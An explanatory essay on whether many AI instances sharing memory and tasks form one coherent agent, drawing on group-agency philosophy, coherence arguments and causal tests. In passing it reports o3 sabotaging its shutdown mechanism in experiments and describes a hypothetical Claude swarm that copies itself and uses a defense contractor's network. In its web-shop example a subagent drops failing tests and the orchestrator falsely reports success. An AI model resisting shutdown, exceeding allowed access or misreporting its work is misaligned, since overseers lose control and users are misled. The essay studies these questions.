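# Whether many AI instances that share memory and tasks form one coherent agent

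## Instances, orchestrators and shared state

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text one token, or small piece, at a time. Its knowledge and tendencies are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Its context is the information available to it at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of any commands it has run. An instance is one run of the model with its own context, and thousands of instances can run on the same weights at once. Running an instance does not change the weights, so instances can share new information only by passing text between their contexts. Each instance is therefore context-bound, meaning that it can draw only on the weights and its own context.

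Many AI systems now put several instances to work on one task. Usually one instance, the orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts to the others, called subagents. The instances are connected by shared state, which is memory, files, task logs or messages that several of them can read and write. The system consists of the instances, their shared state, and the ordinary code that starts the instances and passes text between them. People speak of such a system as a single agent that fixed the bug or wrote the report, although no instance in it sees everything. A long-standing argument in AI safety predicts that capable agents will develop consistent goals and beliefs. To apply that prediction, one has to know whether the agent is the individual instance or the whole system.

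### One task and four instances

Suppose the owner of a small web shop asks a coding system to switch the shop to a new payment provider. In this example, what each instance can see follows the rules that Anthropic documents for its coding tool, Claude Code.

The orchestrator reads the request, looks through a few files and writes three tasks into a task log. Claude Code's agent teams have a log like this. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each task is pending, in progress or completed, and instances can't claim a task until every task it depends on is complete.

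Then the orchestrator starts three subagents, each with a fresh context. Each subagent gets standing instructions, a message from the orchestrator describing its assignment, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code's state. It does not get the owner's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has already read. Subagent A must list every place where the shop's code charges a card, subagent B must find out from the new provider's manual how to charge a card, and subagent C must write tests for the checkout page.

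While going through forty files, A finds a rule that lets customers claim a refund within a year. B reads in the manual that the provider refuses refunds after 180 days. Neither was assigned to look into refunds, so neither reports what it saw. The orchestrator receives three short reports, marks three tasks as completed, writes the new payment code and tells the owner that everything works.

| Instance | In its context | What it passes on | What drops out when it ends |
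|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The owner's request, the plan, three reports | The task log, the new code, a message to the owner | Its reasons for dividing the work as it did |
| Subagent A | Its assignment, forty files of shop code | A list of nine places that charge a card | The one-year refund rule |
| Subagent B | Its assignment, the provider's manual | Instructions for charging a card | The 180-day limit |
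| Subagent C | Its assignment, the checkout page, test output | Twelve tests and the news that they pass | Two tests that it dropped because they failed at random |

The shop now promises refunds that its provider will refuse. The system held both pieces of conflicting information at the same time, but no instance ever saw both. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same weakness in a code review. If the security subagent finds a flaw that matters to the architecture subagent's work, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. After several such handoffs, critical details "are often lost or summarized away."

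The "lost" 180-day limit may well still be stored on a disk somewhere. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file and by default deletes it after 30 days. Until then, the orchestrator can resume a finished subagent with its full history. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the company's hosted service for agents logs every model call, tool call and result, so a whole run can be reconstructed. But the stored limit affects nothing until an instance reads it, and no instance has a reason to look. The task log can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that members of a team sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which leaves the tasks that depend on it waiting unnecessarily.

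Instances in Claude Code are not always identical copies with separate pasts. The orchestrator can start a fork, which inherits the whole conversation up to that point, so the two instances share a past and differ only from then on. A subagent can also run on a different, cheaper model, in which case the instances have different weights.

### The main arrangements

The web shop's system was an orchestrator with subagents, the arrangement Anthropic recommends trying first. Anthropic's research feature, which the company described in June 2025, works the same way. In the passages that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search in parallel and condense their findings before returning them to the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents* adds that another subagent handles the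 citations and that a memory module helps combine the results.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has taken the arrangement much further. Its January 2026 model announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, describes a swarm of up to 100 subagents and up to 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles fixed in advance. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reports results on broad searches that require collecting many separate items. The swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false finds, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator for this and left the subagents unchanged. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* gives a later limit of 300 subagents and describes tasks with over 4,000 tool calls. The swarm now runs on the newer Kimi K3.

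Instances can also work in parallel as peers, without an orchestrator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Each instance worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a common repository. To claim a job, an instance wrote a small text file into a shared folder. If another instance had already claimed that job, the version-control software forced the newcomer to choose a different one. Instances chose their own jobs, usually the next most obvious problem. When an instance finished, a new one replaced it with no context and had to work out the state of the project from progress files that its predecessors had left. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the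 instances produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The arrangement stopped working for a while on the kernel. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each instance could pick its own. But the kernel was one big job, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random in each trial, so that different instances ran into different bugs. He divided the labor from outside the system, by changing the instances' surroundings, and they did not work out the division among themselves.

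In a pipeline, a fixed program decides which instance runs next and what text it receives. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a current version called dynamic workflows, in which an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in phases. While the program runs, ordinary code passes results between agents, and no model decides what runs next. In a contract review example, one instance reads each contract, a second looks for what the first missed, and any contract that fails the second reading goes back to be redone.

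Finally, instances can coordinate by posting to a place that all of them read. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation for a preview feature of the coding tool Antigravity, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. A shared board lets instances pass on findings without a go-between. If A and B had posted everything they noticed, some instance might have compared the two refund rules. According to Anthropic, the typical problem is the reactive loop, in which one instance posts a finding, a second replies, the first responds to the reply, and the exchange uses up tokens without making progress.

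Real systems mix these arrangements, and people disagree about what to call them. In *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, Chopra (2025) objects that developers now use the term "multi-agent system" for applications that are merely orchestrated. Chopra reserves the term for systems whose coordination emerges from the interaction of their parts, as in markets and supply chains, and which no central planner could have designed. By that definition, Carlini's peers are closer to a multi-agent system than Kimi's swarm is.

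Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task, because they duplicate context, send messages and write summaries for one another. This coordination overhead can be reduced. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared older and newer swarms at the coding company Cursor on building a database program from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. The gain in quality over a single agent can still be small. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that on randomly drawn programming tasks parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost, though the gain was larger on hard tasks.

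Zhang also found that, in long runs, a single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept its old conversation. What a user calls one agent may therefore be a series of instances, each continuing from files the last one left. The question of whether many instances form one agent applies to instances that run in sequence as well as those that run in parallel.

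### Money pumps and Dutch books

An agent is coherent here if its preferences and probabilities are consistent, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest expected utility under some single set of values and probabilities. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The agent does not have to calculate expected utilities, as long as its choices match the ones that calculation would give.

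Incoherent preferences expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that is certain to leave the agent worse off. Suppose a tenant prefers the north flat to the central one, the central flat to the south one, and the south flat to the north one, and will pay $100 to move to a flat they prefer. Starting in the south flat, they pay to move to the central flat, then to the north flat, then back to the south flat. They are now $300 poorer in the flat where they started, and given their preferences they would pay to go round again. No set of values for the flats fits these choices, because the north flat would have to be worth more than itself.

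The equivalent for probabilities is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent gives a 60% probability that a program will ship by Friday and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that it won't. At those odds, a ticket that pays $10 if the program ships by Friday is worth $6 to the agent, and so is a ticket that pays $10 if it doesn't. The agent buys both for $12, but only one pays out, so it loses $2 whatever happens. The seller needs no inside knowledge of the program. If the two probabilities had added up to 100%, the tickets would have cost $10 together and the agent would have broken even.

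An agent with such flaws gives away resources it could have used to pursue its goals, whatever they are. Many writers on AI risk therefore predict that AI agents will become more coherent as they become more capable. They expect developers to train out damaging mistakes, users to abandon systems that keep making them, and capable enough agents to notice and correct their own. Coherence pressure is any process that makes something more coherent because incoherence puts it at a disadvantage. People disagree about how much the theorems behind the two examples support the prediction.

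### Two questions about one system

The prediction is about agents, but when there are several instances, it is unclear what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical Claude agent that makes 17 copies of itself and works with several other companies' models to speed up a home internet connection. Months later, the FBI arrives because something in the swarm has been using a defense contractor's network. The Claudes could be counted as one agent because they started out identical, or as 18 because each has its own tasks and memory.

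That is a question about whether the system has beliefs and goals of its own, beyond those of its instances, and acts on them. Coherence pressure raises a separate question about what happens to the system. When its parts contradict each other and it does worse as a result, does anything change to make the whole more consistent? A system can be under this pressure whether or not it is an agent. Some agents may not be under it at all, so even if a swarm is an agent, it does not follow that the swarm will become coherent.

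Currency markets face pressure to keep their exchange rates consistent, even though they are not agents. Suppose one bank gives $110 for €100, a second gives £88 for $110, and a third gives €102 for £88. Each rate may look reasonable to the bank that quotes it, but together they form a money pump. Anyone who starts with €100 and makes all three trades takes €2 from the banks each time. Traders do this, and their orders move the rates until, soon, €100 comes back as €100, less fees. The rates become consistent because the inconsistency cost the banks money, yet hardly anyone would say the market has a goal.

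Arbel and colleagues expect something similar of AI systems, but in their account the pressure eventually produces an agent. They propose a legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, owned by humans and run by a changing collection of AIs. The AIs in charge need the corporation's money and computing power for their own goals, so they have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs. Corporations whose AIs choose badly waste their resources and fail. They argue that the surviving corporations eventually each pursue one coherent set of goals, whatever mix of AIs they started with.

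The web shop's four instances are an example of an agent without pressure, if we assume they were one agent with one goal and one plan. That agent had contradictory information about refunds, but the shop's owner is the one who will lose money, perhaps eight months later, when a customer asks for a refund and the provider refuses it. By then, the instances will have long since ended and the tool will have deleted their transcripts. Unless the owner's complaint reaches the developer and changes the next round of training, the next shop to ask for the same job will get a new orchestrator with the same weights, which will be just as likely to ask its subagents about charges and forget about refunds.

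## Counting agents by their beliefs and goals

The owner of the web shop would probably say that one agent switched the payment provider. Whether that is true depends on where the agent's boundary lies. Philosophers have proposed several ways to draw this boundary, mostly for a single conversation between a user and a model, and they disagree even about that case.

### Weights, hardware, conversations and systems

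The simplest candidate is the model itself, meaning the weights and the function they define. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes the philosopher David Chalmers's reasons for rejecting it. A model is an abstract object that might never run on any machine. It stays the same while a conversation changes, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and goals fits it. For example, other people were probably using the same weights to write wedding speeches while the shop's orchestrator was planning.

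Counting agents by hardware would split one conversation among several agents and assign strangers' conversations to the same agent. A server in New York may compute one reply and a server in Texas the next, while a single chip processes many people's conversations at once.

Many recent writers therefore prefer the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Each of the shop's subagents was a virtual instance. But some services switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers wants the user to be talking to the same thing throughout, so he settles on the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

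Beckmann and Butlin continue to favor the virtual instance because it carries forward more than the text. At every token, the model computes and stores vectors, lists of numbers that it can use when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model at least 20 times smaller than the leading ones, the 101st token has 64,000 connections to the 100 tokens before it, and each connection carries 128 numbers. A different model can't use these vectors and has to compute its own from the text.

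A system of several instances is much less tightly connected than a single instance. When the orchestrator read B's report, it received B's words but none of the vectors behind them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a transcript and similar weights are not enough to join even the successive steps of one conversation into a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin can answer Birch by pointing to the stored vectors, but that answer doesn't apply to an orchestrator and three subagents that exchange only text. If the unit has to be a mind with rich inner connections, it can be no larger than a single instance. But an agent may need less than that. Many philosophers count companies as agents, even though companies run on documents and on what their employees tell each other.

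Some proposals draw the boundary around more than one instance. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, lists six boundaries that Douglas and colleagues distinguish, including a collective and a model together with the system around it. Douglas and colleagues tested whether models can adopt these pictures of themselves and whether doing so changes their behavior. Loi notes that a model can adopt a boundary without that boundary being the right one.

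### Bundles of beliefs and desires

Arbel and colleagues need to count agents because they want the law to deter AI agents directly, and a penalty deters only if it falls on the thing whose goals it frustrates. Their story of the 18 Claudes and the defense contractor's network shows how little it helps to count by model weights or by instance. The Claudes consulted a service running on OpenAI's GPT-7, while small agents running on the open-weight Chinese model Qwen probed nearby access points, consulted a crowd-sourced mapping service and passed data back to the Claudes. By the time the FBI arrives, the Qwen agents no longer exist. Something that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the routes, and nobody claims it. Counting by weights would group all the Claudes together, perhaps including one that belongs to a stranger. Counting by instance would produce dozens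 of suspects, many of which have ended.

Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, a principle they call psychological individuation, which goes back to John Locke's account of persons. In their version, mental states belong to the same thinker if they tend to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states typically do. For example, a belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry belong together if they lead someone to take an umbrella. Arbel and colleagues don't require consciousness, only that a collection of instances behaves as if it were rationally pursuing goals.

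They use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain what the law has to track. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and may give Betty her money before a court can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

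Whether AI instances count as one agent depends on whether their goals are indexical. An agent meets an indexical goal only by achieving it itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If subagent C's goal is for the checkout tests to get written, another instance can meet that goal by finishing them. But if C's goal is to write the tests itself, it is in competition with any instance that replaces it.

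There is a little evidence about which kind of goal current models have. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that they had no other copies and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The experiments support that conclusion only weakly, because the effect was comparatively small and a prompt about never running again might increase resistance even in a model that gives no weight to its copies.

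Locke's test is hard for context-bound instances to pass. Subagent B had read that the provider refuses refunds after 180 days but left this out of its report, so the belief couldn't interact with any of the orchestrator's beliefs or goals and, by Locke's test, belonged only to B.

### Acting as a group and committing to unity

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an account of group agents with companies, courts and states in mind. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) builds on their 2011 book and gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), the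 2011 book treats these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient.

These conditions don't require any one member to know everything. A company can believe that an invoice is unpaid because its ledger says so, even if no employee remembers the invoice, and it acts on that belief when it sends a reminder. A task log can hold beliefs for context-bound instances in the same way. But a record counts as a belief only if it guides action, so the 180-day limit in B's saved transcript did not count, because it did not guide any action.

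Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent. List gives the example of workers on strike, who act together and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individual workers. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are even further from being an agent. Members of a group agent, however, can disagree deeply about its direction. The test is whether observers need to attribute beliefs and goals to the whole group to explain its behavior. If they do, List argues, they have provisional grounds for thinking that the group really has them, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they need them to explain what they observe. List treats this as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds instead that anything is an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behavior usefully and extensively.

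In the later paper *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) also requires a group to authorize a voice that speaks for it and to be able to make commitments. The orchestrator was such a voice in the shop's system. It spoke for three subagents when it told the owner that everything worked, although it had never seen their contexts.

List and Pettit consider rules for combining members' opinions into a group opinion, and they proved that many such rules can turn consistent opinions into inconsistent ones. Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, argues that they should not look for rationality in these rules, because combining opinions is not itself reasoning. On her view, an agent exists where there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which means resolving contradictions, working out what one's beliefs imply and deciding what to do in light of all of them. This unity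 always takes effort, even within one human being. The effort can extend over a group of people who deliberate as one, or cover only part of a human life, so that one body contains more than one agent.

On this view, a system can be an agent and still contain contradictions, as long as it works to remove them. The shop's system did little to remove its own. Neither A nor B was assigned to check its findings against the other's. Only the orchestrator tried to reconcile the findings, and it worked from three short reports.

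It is also unclear how an instance could keep a commitment. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that a language model won't recall what it committed to unless someone puts the earlier text back into its context. Developers can work around this by giving every new instance the same standing instruction, such as to settle any conflicts in the log before doing anything else. The commitment would then outlast each instance and hold for as long as the instruction stays in place.

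Pettit holds that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how they could undertake this as a group without already being an agent. Most AI systems avoid this problem. In a coding system, for example, a developer can write the procedures for reasoning together before any instance starts.

### Four test cases

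None of these philosophers designed their criteria for orchestrators and subagents. Applied to four simple cases, the criteria give the following results.

| Case | Bundles of beliefs and desires | List and Pettit's conditions | Commitment to rational unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies that never communicate | Two agents, with a doubt if their goals are the same | Two agents | Two agents |
| Copies that share a log and a goal | One, if it doesn't matter to them which copy succeeds | One, if the log guides what they do | One, if they work to reconcile what is in the log |
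| Different models that share a log and a goal | As for copies, but their goals are less likely to match | As for copies | As for copies |
| An orchestrator whose subagents work like function calls | One agent | One agent, the orchestrator | One agent, the orchestrator |

Suppose two shops in different cities each ask an instance of the same model to switch payment providers. Neither instance can learn what the other has found, so they can't share beliefs, act together or settle a disagreement. The doubt in the table comes from the twins. If both instances wanted shops to have working payments, no matter which instance did the work, their goals would match like those of the second Anna and Betty. Locke's test would still count them as two agents, because one's beliefs couldn't combine with the other's desires. In practice, their goals would probably differ because each instance has its own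 shop to take care of.

Carlini's 16 compiler-writing instances come close to the case of copies with a shared log and goal. They had the same weights, a common repository and progress files. No instance lasted the full two weeks, so it is natural to explain the steady progress by saying the group had a goal and kept track of how far it had come. The setup, which kept starting new instances on the same project, could also explain it. The group looked least like one agent when it tried to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 instances fixed the same bug in their compiler and overwrote one another's fixes. Anyone treating the group as a single agent would have predicted one fix. The group may have met List and Pettit's conditions while it worked through separate tests and failed them on the kernel. As for Rovane's criterion, claiming jobs in a shared folder prevents collisions but doesn't reconcile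 what different instances believe.

Replacing some of the copies with a different company's model changes nothing in principle. List holds that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", so an agent's parts need not all have the same weights. In practice it makes a difference, because copies start with the same knowledge and tendencies, which don't have to be written in the log. Different models may fill in the unstated parts of a goal differently, such as how much risk to take or when to stop and ask the owner.

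The orchestrator case matters most for the web shop. When an orchestrator calls subagents as functions, it gives each one an input and gets back a result, and nothing else passes between them. These subagents resemble the small Qwen agents in the network story, which Arbel and colleagues suggest may just be appendages of a larger agent. The orchestrator has beliefs and goals and acts on them, so it meets List and Pettit's conditions on its own, and calling the whole system a group agent adds little. In Townsend's account of Pettit's theory, a group that acts only through one authorized spokesperson is an agent in a merely redundant sense, because anything we say about the group's beliefs we could say about the spokesperson's.

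What went wrong with the refunds depends on where the agent's boundary lies. If the agent was the orchestrator, it had never seen either refund rule, so it was ignorant but could still be coherent. If the agent was the whole system, it was incoherent, because it had both rules and still told the owner that everything worked. The same four transcripts support both descriptions. A and B were also not quite function calls, since A had to decide which parts of forty files mattered.

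### Objections

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many systems sold as groups of agents lack autonomy, social interaction and other properties that researchers on multi-agent systems have long associated with the term. If they are right, asking how many agents combine into one may be a mistake, because the parts aren't agents.

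That would be a problem for calling subagents a team, but the system could still be an agent. People are agents before they form a country, but according to the essay *Decomposing Agency*, the parts of an agent don't have to be agents themselves. One component might hold the goals and another might have the ability to carry them out. Under one older definition from computer science, Subagent A would be an agent even though it lacks autonomy. A thing becomes an agent under that definition when it takes on a goal, even someone else's, and is autonomous only if it generates its own goals.

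Perrier and Bennett object more broadly that systems built on language models struggle to meet any criterion of agency, even with memory and tools, because a small change in wording can change their behavior and repeating a prompt can give a different answer. For them, an agent has to be identifiable and stay recognizably the same over time. This counts against treating a single instance as a lasting agent more than against treating the whole system as one, since Carlini's instances were temporary but the repository and its progress files remained.

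Another objection is that the instances of one model should count as one agent because they all have the same manner and values, but sharing these doesn't give them a common goal. Beckmann and Butlin take a version of the idea seriously for minds. On what they call the model-persona view, stretches of different conversations belong to one mind if the same model is adopting the same persona in them. But Loi argues that different bearers can have the same character, and that one bearer can persist through a change of character. Someone else can play a guitar solo that experienced listeners recognize as being in David Gilmour's style, and two guitarists who both play like Gilmour are still two guitarists. Similarly, two instances with identical manners and scruples can bargain against each other over a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller, though their shared character may help each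 predict the other.

The most damaging objection to this inquiry is that counting agents by their coherence makes it circular to ask whether agents are coherent. Suppose the web shop's system contradicts itself about refunds. A defender of the prediction that capable agents become coherent can reply that the system was four agents, each of them consistent. The defender can split any incoherent agent this way until the pieces are coherent, so no observation could count against the prediction. Perrier and Bennett come close to this circularity by listing consistency among the preconditions of agency.

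The reasoning is less circular if an agent needs only some coherence. Arbel and colleagues look for "relatively coherent goals", and Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, asks for some unity of purpose. The tenant who pays $300 to end up back in the same flat is consistent enough to compare the flats and arrange the moves, so the tenant is one agent with a flaw. This leaves open whether such flaws disappear as agents become more capable. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose view Beckmann and Butlin describe, look for units whose behavior fits a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Dividing the tenant into three people with one preference each would make it hard to explain why all three always move together.

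Even a low threshold for coherence can distort the evidence. Researchers who study only systems that have passed a test of coherence will find that agents are more coherent than systems in general, whether or not any pressure made them so. It is safer to decide which systems count as agents by some other means and measure their coherence afterwards. List and Pettit's conditions leave some room for this, because a system can act on its beliefs while a few of them conflict. Rovane's criterion does too, because a system can be committed to a unity it hasn't reached.

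Another option is to draw the boundary by cause and effect. Methods based on causal abstraction try to make this precise by comparing a simple description of a system with what happens when someone changes its parts. The orchestrator would have written different payment code if A's list had named a tenth place where the shop charges a card, but the same code if the provider's manual had allowed refunds for two years instead of 180 days.

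## Formal tests of whether a group acts as one agent

Drawing a boundary by cause and effect takes experiments, in which someone changes one thing and records what else changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents this way, roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it won't change if the pipe gets wider.

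### Rules that respond to other rules

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse runs left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with 90% probability and otherwise in the left one. A causal game represents this as variables joined by arrows. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese.

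Each variable also has a mechanism variable, which describes the rule behind it. The rule for the mouse's position is that it slips a quarter of the time, and the rule for the cheese is the 90% probability. The rule for the choice is the mouse's policy of running right. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough rounds to learn this. The mouse starts running left, while its chance of slipping stays the same. Its policy has changed because the rule for the cheese changed, and this kind of response is the sign of an agent.

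The mouse had to learn about the change before it could respond to it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. They treat a program that has finished learning the same way. A language model instance is a less clear case, because its weights are fixed but a sentence in its context can change what it does. Whether it adapts to a change, as an agent would, depends on whether its context includes information about that change.

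### Replacing a group with one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this approach to groups. It defines an agent relative to a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and a standard of rationality. Its main standard is best response, which means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility given the rules, or mechanisms, that everything else follows. Something is an agent with that utility function if its policy meets the standard in every setting of those mechanisms, including settings that never occur in practice.

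Almost anything is trivially an agent by this definition. If every outcome has the same value, every policy is a best response, so even a rock counts as an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two settings. This excludes the rock but not a river that changes course after a landslide, because the river's behavior also fits a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value. An experimenter therefore has to specify a utility function that rules out some responses.

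To test a group, they compare a detailed model that contains every member with a simple model that has one agent in the group's place. The group acts as one agent if, for every change *y* that has a counterpart in the simple model,

P(τ(V) after *y*) = P(V\* after ω(*y*))

V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V\* for those in the one-agent model, while τ translates outcomes and ω translates changes from the first model to the second. Changing the group and then simplifying the result must give the same probabilities as simplifying the change and then making it in the one-agent model. The equation must also hold when nobody changes anything. Under List's test, a group is an agent if observers need to attribute beliefs and goals to it to explain its behavior. The equation adds the requirement that this attribution predict what the group would do in other circumstances.

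### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic programs, a common design in reinforcement learning, have two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its score depends only on its accuracy. The actor chooses an action, and its score is the reward the critic predicted for that action. Neither part maximizes the actual reward. A critic that correctly predicts failure scores as well as one that correctly predicts success, and an actor scores well with a useless action if the critic overrates it.

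Suppose such a program controls the mouse, with a reward of 1 for getting the cheese. If the mouse runs right, it either ends up on the right and probably finds the cheese, or slips to the left and probably doesn't. The critic's most accurate prediction for running right is therefore

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and its prediction for running left is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The actor chooses right. If the cheese is then mostly on the left, the two predictions swap and the actor chooses left. A single agent whose only goal was the cheese would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step program with two actions and two states, this holds for all probabilities of slipping and reward. The whole program therefore acts as one agent that maximizes reward, although neither part does.

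Kenton and colleagues had proposed the one-agent model but had not shown why it was legitimate. The proof matters for safety because a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram shows no incentive for either the actor or the critic to control where the mouse ends up, so someone who checked only the parts would miss what the program is steering toward.

The one-agent model covers changes to the ice, the cheese and the action, but it has no critic. So it would not predict that the mouse would run away from the cheese if someone fixed the critic's predictions at the wrong values.

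A group can fail the test even if its members have the same goal. Suppose two programmers each choose an old or a new format for exchanging data. Each gets 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. But if both programmers use the old one, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay with it. The detailed model allows two stable outcomes and the one-agent model only one, so the equation fails. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair would pass if each programmer chose on the assumption that the other would adapt. Whether a group is one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about each other as well as on what they want.

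### Ruling out an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that under three assumptions a group can't be a non-trivial agent:

- No member's policy changes in response to a change in any other mechanism.
- The simple model keeps apart all the situations on which the group's decision depends.
- For every setting of the simple model, there is a change to the detailed model that produces it.

If no member's policy ever changes, the group's response to a given situation can't change either. This assumes that the model keeps different situations apart. Otherwise, a group can seem to change its policy when it hasn't. Suppose a bank's clerks approve a loan for anyone who earns over $50,000, and a model records only that people applied. In a recession, fewer applicants earn that much, so the bank approves a smaller share and seems to have become more cautious, though every clerk still follows the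 same rule. A model that includes incomes shows that the bank's approval rule hasn't changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue against each other and which may fail if they collude. Whether the result applies to language models depends on what counts as an instance's policy. If everything an instance reads is input to a fixed policy, the assumption about members' policies holds for any system whose weights don't change, but the result then rules out agency for a single instance too. It seems more useful to treat an instance's instructions and background as setting its policy. The assumption then usually fails, so the result doesn't apply.

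### Five countries and three voting rules

Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total, by amounts that vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers reduced individual citizens' desire for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute.

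The one-agent model replaced each country's citizens with a single agent that had preferences of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences affect the single agent's preferences. The researchers then tested the model on 500 new examples and compared it with a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution levels.

| Voting rule | How the country decides | Baseline error | One-agent model's error | Change in error |
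|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best option, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | The country takes the median vote | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | One randomly chosen citizen's preferences decide | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The result for VCG voting was a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form the model assumes, so the only errors left come from the network's estimates. Median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country voting this way would behave like one agent. Part of the failure under a random dictator is due to chance, since the dictator is redrawn each time and no model can predict whose preferences will be selected, even if each dictator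 is perfectly consistent.

The citizens were the same under all three rules, so whether a group acts as one agent can depend on how it combines its members' preferences. Testing the instances of an AI system one by one would therefore not be enough to show whether they act as one agent.

### What a test of an orchestrator might look like

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their approach could apply to language model agents that share memory or exchange messages, but they don't test this. The following example only illustrates how such a test might work.

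Suppose the web shop's orchestrator assigns the checkout page to one subagent and the payment code to another. Each subagent can write prices in an old or a new format. The experimenter hypothesizes that the system is one agent that places no value on a shop with mismatched formats, some value on a working shop with the old format, and more on a working shop with the new format. The experimenter writes down what such an agent would do after each of the following changes, then runs the system many times with and without that change.

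| Change | Response that counts for one agent | Response that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner tells the orchestrator that the shop's accounting software can't read the new format | Both subagents use the old format | Only one of them does |
| The manual, which only the payment subagent reads, now says that the provider rejects the new format | The checkout page uses the old format too | Only the payment code uses the old format |
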